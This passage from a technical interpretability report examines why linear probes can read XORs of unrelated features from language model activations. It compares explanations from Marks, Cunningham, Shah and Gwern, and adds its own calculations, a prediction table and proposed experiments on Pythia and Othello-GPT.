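He gave attention heads as an example. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens using a softmax, which exponentiates each token's score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Suppose head C gives a score of 3 to the speaker's name and to "not", and 0 to the 12 other tokens. It then puts 63 per cent of its attention on the name when "not" is absent and 38 per cent when "not" is present. Head D gives the name the same score but gives "not" a score of 0, so its attention on the name only falls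 from 63 to 61 per cent.

If the two heads write the name in perpendicular directions with equal strength, the difference between Alice and Bob rotates by about 13 degrees when "not" appears. These numbers are an illustration calculated for this report. One head alone would only shorten the difference, which doesn't make the XOR separable. With several heads, the direction changes too, which fits Marks's finding that the XOR survived after he centred the two groups of sentences separately.

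Similar interference could occur if b pushes a neuron close to saturation and so reduces its response to a. Cunningham expected networks to tolerate this interference because it lets them fit more computation into the same number of layers. He also expected the XOR's margin to be small, since the two versions of a would be nearly alike.

He proposed training a small model on features whose XORs wouldn't help with its training task, then probing for those XORs. Newgas later ran a similar experiment with ANDs, and the XORs were readable. This supports the mechanism, though the training in his network rewarded an interaction between every pair of inputs.

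### Many useful features

Marks gave most weight to a different explanation, that a probe can build the XOR from other features that are useful to the model. If a is "the first name is Michael" and b is "the last name is Jordan", their AND picks out Michael Jordan, which is useful for a language model to represent. A probe can then compute a ⊕ b from a, b and their AND. The combination of "Alice" and "not" has no such meaning. But the model might compute many other useful features, each slightly correlated with that AND beyond its correlation with "Alice" or "not" alone, and a probe could add up their signals.

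Marks favoured this explanation but found it hard to believe, because his probes were almost perfect. That accuracy would require either very many such features or a few with strong correlations and little noise. By our calculation, if a and b are perfectly readable and n features each have an interaction term δ times as large as their own independent noise, the best linear probe for the XOR has an accuracy of about Φ(δ√n/4), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

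| Interaction relative to noise (δ) | Features needed for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,700 |
| 0.2 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 350 |
| 1 | 87 |

LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations, so it can't supply 8,700 independent signals. But a few hundred features with moderate interactions would be enough, and short, uniform sentences contain little other variation to act as noise. Marks's explanation is therefore more plausible for his dataset than for product reviews. The same calculation applies to interference, with heads and neurons in place of useful features.

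### XORs computed on purpose

Shah divided the explanations into two classes. In the incidental class, the XOR is a side effect, as in Roger's random networks and Cunningham's proposal. In the utility class, training rewards the network for computing XORs because later layers can use them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts a related speculation by Nanda and his co-authors that models often represent knowledge linearly because matrix multiplication can easily extract a different set of linear features for each neuron.

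Marks objected that the XORs in his experiments seemed useless. Usefulness could explain them only if the model learned a general mechanism for computing XORs, without first identifying which ones it would need. He also thought this mechanism would need limits, because it would go on to compute XORs of XORs unless the network somehow recorded which directions were basic.

Shah suggested a narrower tendency to combine features with "not", which would avoid this problem but can't explain has_true ⊕ has_banana. Shah thought both kinds of explanation were probably true to some extent, with usefulness explaining the prominent XORs and accident explaining the rest.

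Gwern, a writer on AI, suggested why a transformer might compute XORs that have no evident use. Its early layers have no summary from an earlier pass to indicate the task, so it could help to compute many complicated functions of the input at once and let later layers select the useful ones. He compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed and often random network produces many nonlinear functions of its input and training adjusts only the readout. Marks considered a similar possibility, in which the first few layers compute XORs indiscriminately and later layers compute them only when needed. He noted that this would explain has_alice ⊕ has_not better than has_alice ⊕ label, because the label depends on whether the sentence is true, which a model can hardly determine in its first layers.

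If Gwern's version is right, useless XORs should disappear when a model reaches very low loss, because it has nothing left to learn from them. Training methods that favour sparsity should also remove them, and so should distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Deleting them from an ordinary model might damage its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

The missing colour feature in Othello-GPT fits the first of these predictions, since the network predicts legal moves almost perfectly. But Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, and 5.17 per cent of its predictions were illegal. If useless XORs disappear only at very low loss, colour should have been easier to read from this version. Instead, the linear probe's error was higher, at 23.6 to 24.3 per cent, although this version also tracked the board less well.

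### The decay postulate

An explanation of pairwise XORs also has to explain why a network doesn't fill up with XORs of three or more features. Shah suggested a "decay postulate", under which an incidental XOR is less salient in the activations the more basic features it combines. A network with N basic features would then have roughly N²/2 noticeable XORs, mostly of pairs, rather than 2^N. The postulate also explains why basic features are more salient than XORs, since a basic feature isn't a combination.

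Shah expected the same pattern from utility explanations, because a network trained with weight decay keeps its large weights for the most useful features. In his view, the size of the weights is enough to mark which features are basic, so the network needs no separate record of them.

How fast must the decay be? Suppose that each extra feature multiplies the length of an XOR's direction by ρ, so that pairs have strength ρ and triples ρ², relative to 1 for a basic feature. With N balanced, independent features in separate directions, the total variance of all the basic features and XORs, counted in units of one basic feature's variance, is

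[(1 + ρ²)^N − 1] / ρ².

With ρ = 0.1 and N = 100, the basic features contribute 100 units and the XORs about 70. With N = 1,000, the XORs contribute some 2,100 times as much as the basic features, because there are so many of them. A fixed rate of decay is therefore not enough. The XORs stay in the background only if ρ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. (The model and its figures are this section's own.)

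Random ReLU layers with dense inputs meet this condition. The interaction between a typical pair of features was about 0.8/√N times a single feature's effect. If interactions among triples and larger groups decayed at the same rate, all XORs together would have only about 40 per cent of the basic features' variance. A layer that spreads its limited nonlinearity over many features needs no special mechanism to produce this decay. The decay may be slower when features are sparse, or when training favours particular combinations.

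In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one reader suggested instead that the model combines only very salient features, such as those tied to particular tokens. The commenter guessed that Marks's features were all among the 50 most salient, which would allow 1,225 pairs. Marks doubted that the truth of a statement was that salient in ordinary text. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction by comparing XORs of more and less salient features in the same sentences.

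Three-way XORs would be the natural test of decay, but Marks's main dataset is poorly suited to it. In that dataset, has_not ⊕ label means "the city is in the named country", so has_alice ⊕ has_not ⊕ label is also a two-way XOR of the speaker and a simple fact. Likewise, has_alice ⊕ label could count as a three-way XOR of the speaker, the negation and the fact. Marks found has_alice ⊕ label decodable, which would be evidence against decay if the fact is a basic feature for the model, but not if the truth of the sentence is. A better dataset would combine three unrelated words, for example by adding "banana" or "shed" to sentences with "Alice" or "Bob" and with or without "not".

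### What the explanations predict

The predictions in the table all concern XORs with no evident use. Most are this report's inferences, because the people who proposed the explanations worked out only some of the predictions. Those marked "fits" or "against" have been tested on a language model, and the rest are untested.

| Explanation | Scrambled network | Step-0 checkpoint | Successive layers | Three-way XORs | Salience |
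|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance from high dimension | Decodable (against) | Decodable | Decodable wherever a and b are strong and have mixed | Weaker than pairs | Low (fits) |
| Interference (Cunningham) | Weak or absent (fits) | Weak or absent | Stronger as shared heads and neurons accumulate (fits weakly) | Weaker than pairs | Low (fits) |
| Many correlated features (Marks) | Absent (fits) | Absent | Stronger as the model computes more features (fits weakly) | Weaker than pairs | Low (fits) |
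| Use in later computation (Shah) | Absent (fits) | Absent | Present before the layers that might use it (weakly against) | Rare | Low (fits) |
| General-purpose early computation (Gwern) | Absent if the functions must be learned (fits) | Same as scrambled | Early, then fading (weakly against) | Some decodable | No clear prediction |

The scrambled-network column is based on has_alice ⊕ has_not in one scrambled copy of LLaMA-2-13B. The salience column is based on Marks's PCA plots, where the XOR appeared only after the basic features. Every verdict on successive layers comes from Dumas's comment about Pythia-70m, so none of those verdicts is strong evidence.

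The only explanation that a direct test contradicts is that XOR representations arise by chance in high dimensions. A version of this explanation in which attention must first learn to gather the two words would be consistent with the test, but it would be hard to distinguish from interference in the MLPs.

If XORs really do appear only at the last layer of Pythia-70m, only the final readout, which turns activations into next-word predictions, can use them. This counts against both Shah's and Gwern's kinds of deliberate computation, at least in that model. Othello-GPT adds a little to the case against Gwern's, since linear probes for colour failed at its early layers as well as its late ones. But its "mine" and "theirs" features behave just as a utility explanation predicts for an XOR that the network needs, since linear probes read them almost perfectly and changing them changes the model's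 moves.

Interference and Marks's many correlated features can't be distinguished using the existing results. Both depend on training, produce low-salience XORs and allow decay, but they might differ when the text changes. If the signal comes from other features that correlate with "Alice" AND "not" in sentences about cities, an XOR probe trained on those sentences should fail on sentences about another topic, such as chemistry. If it comes from interference in heads that carry both words, the probe should transfer as long as the same heads carry them in the new sentences.

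Cunningham also suggested disabling the heads and neurons that matter for a and checking whether a ⊕ b remains readable. He had less confidence in this test because it might remove an XOR that the model had learned to compute, or leave enough of the signal for a probe to use.

Shah's and Gwern's explanations are also hard to tell apart with the existing data, because both allow a model to compute XORs that it never uses. Training checkpoints could separate them. Under Shah's explanation, the XORs that remain useful should persist, while under Gwern's, the useless ones should rise and then fade as the loss approaches its minimum. The step-0 checkpoint would also test chance mixing on the developers' own starting weights. It would be better to use a larger Pythia model than the 70m version, with Marks's sentences, and to probe the same number of layers at every checkpoint. But language models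 may never get close enough to minimum loss for the fading to appear, so a small network like Othello-GPT, saved throughout training, might be a better place to look for it.
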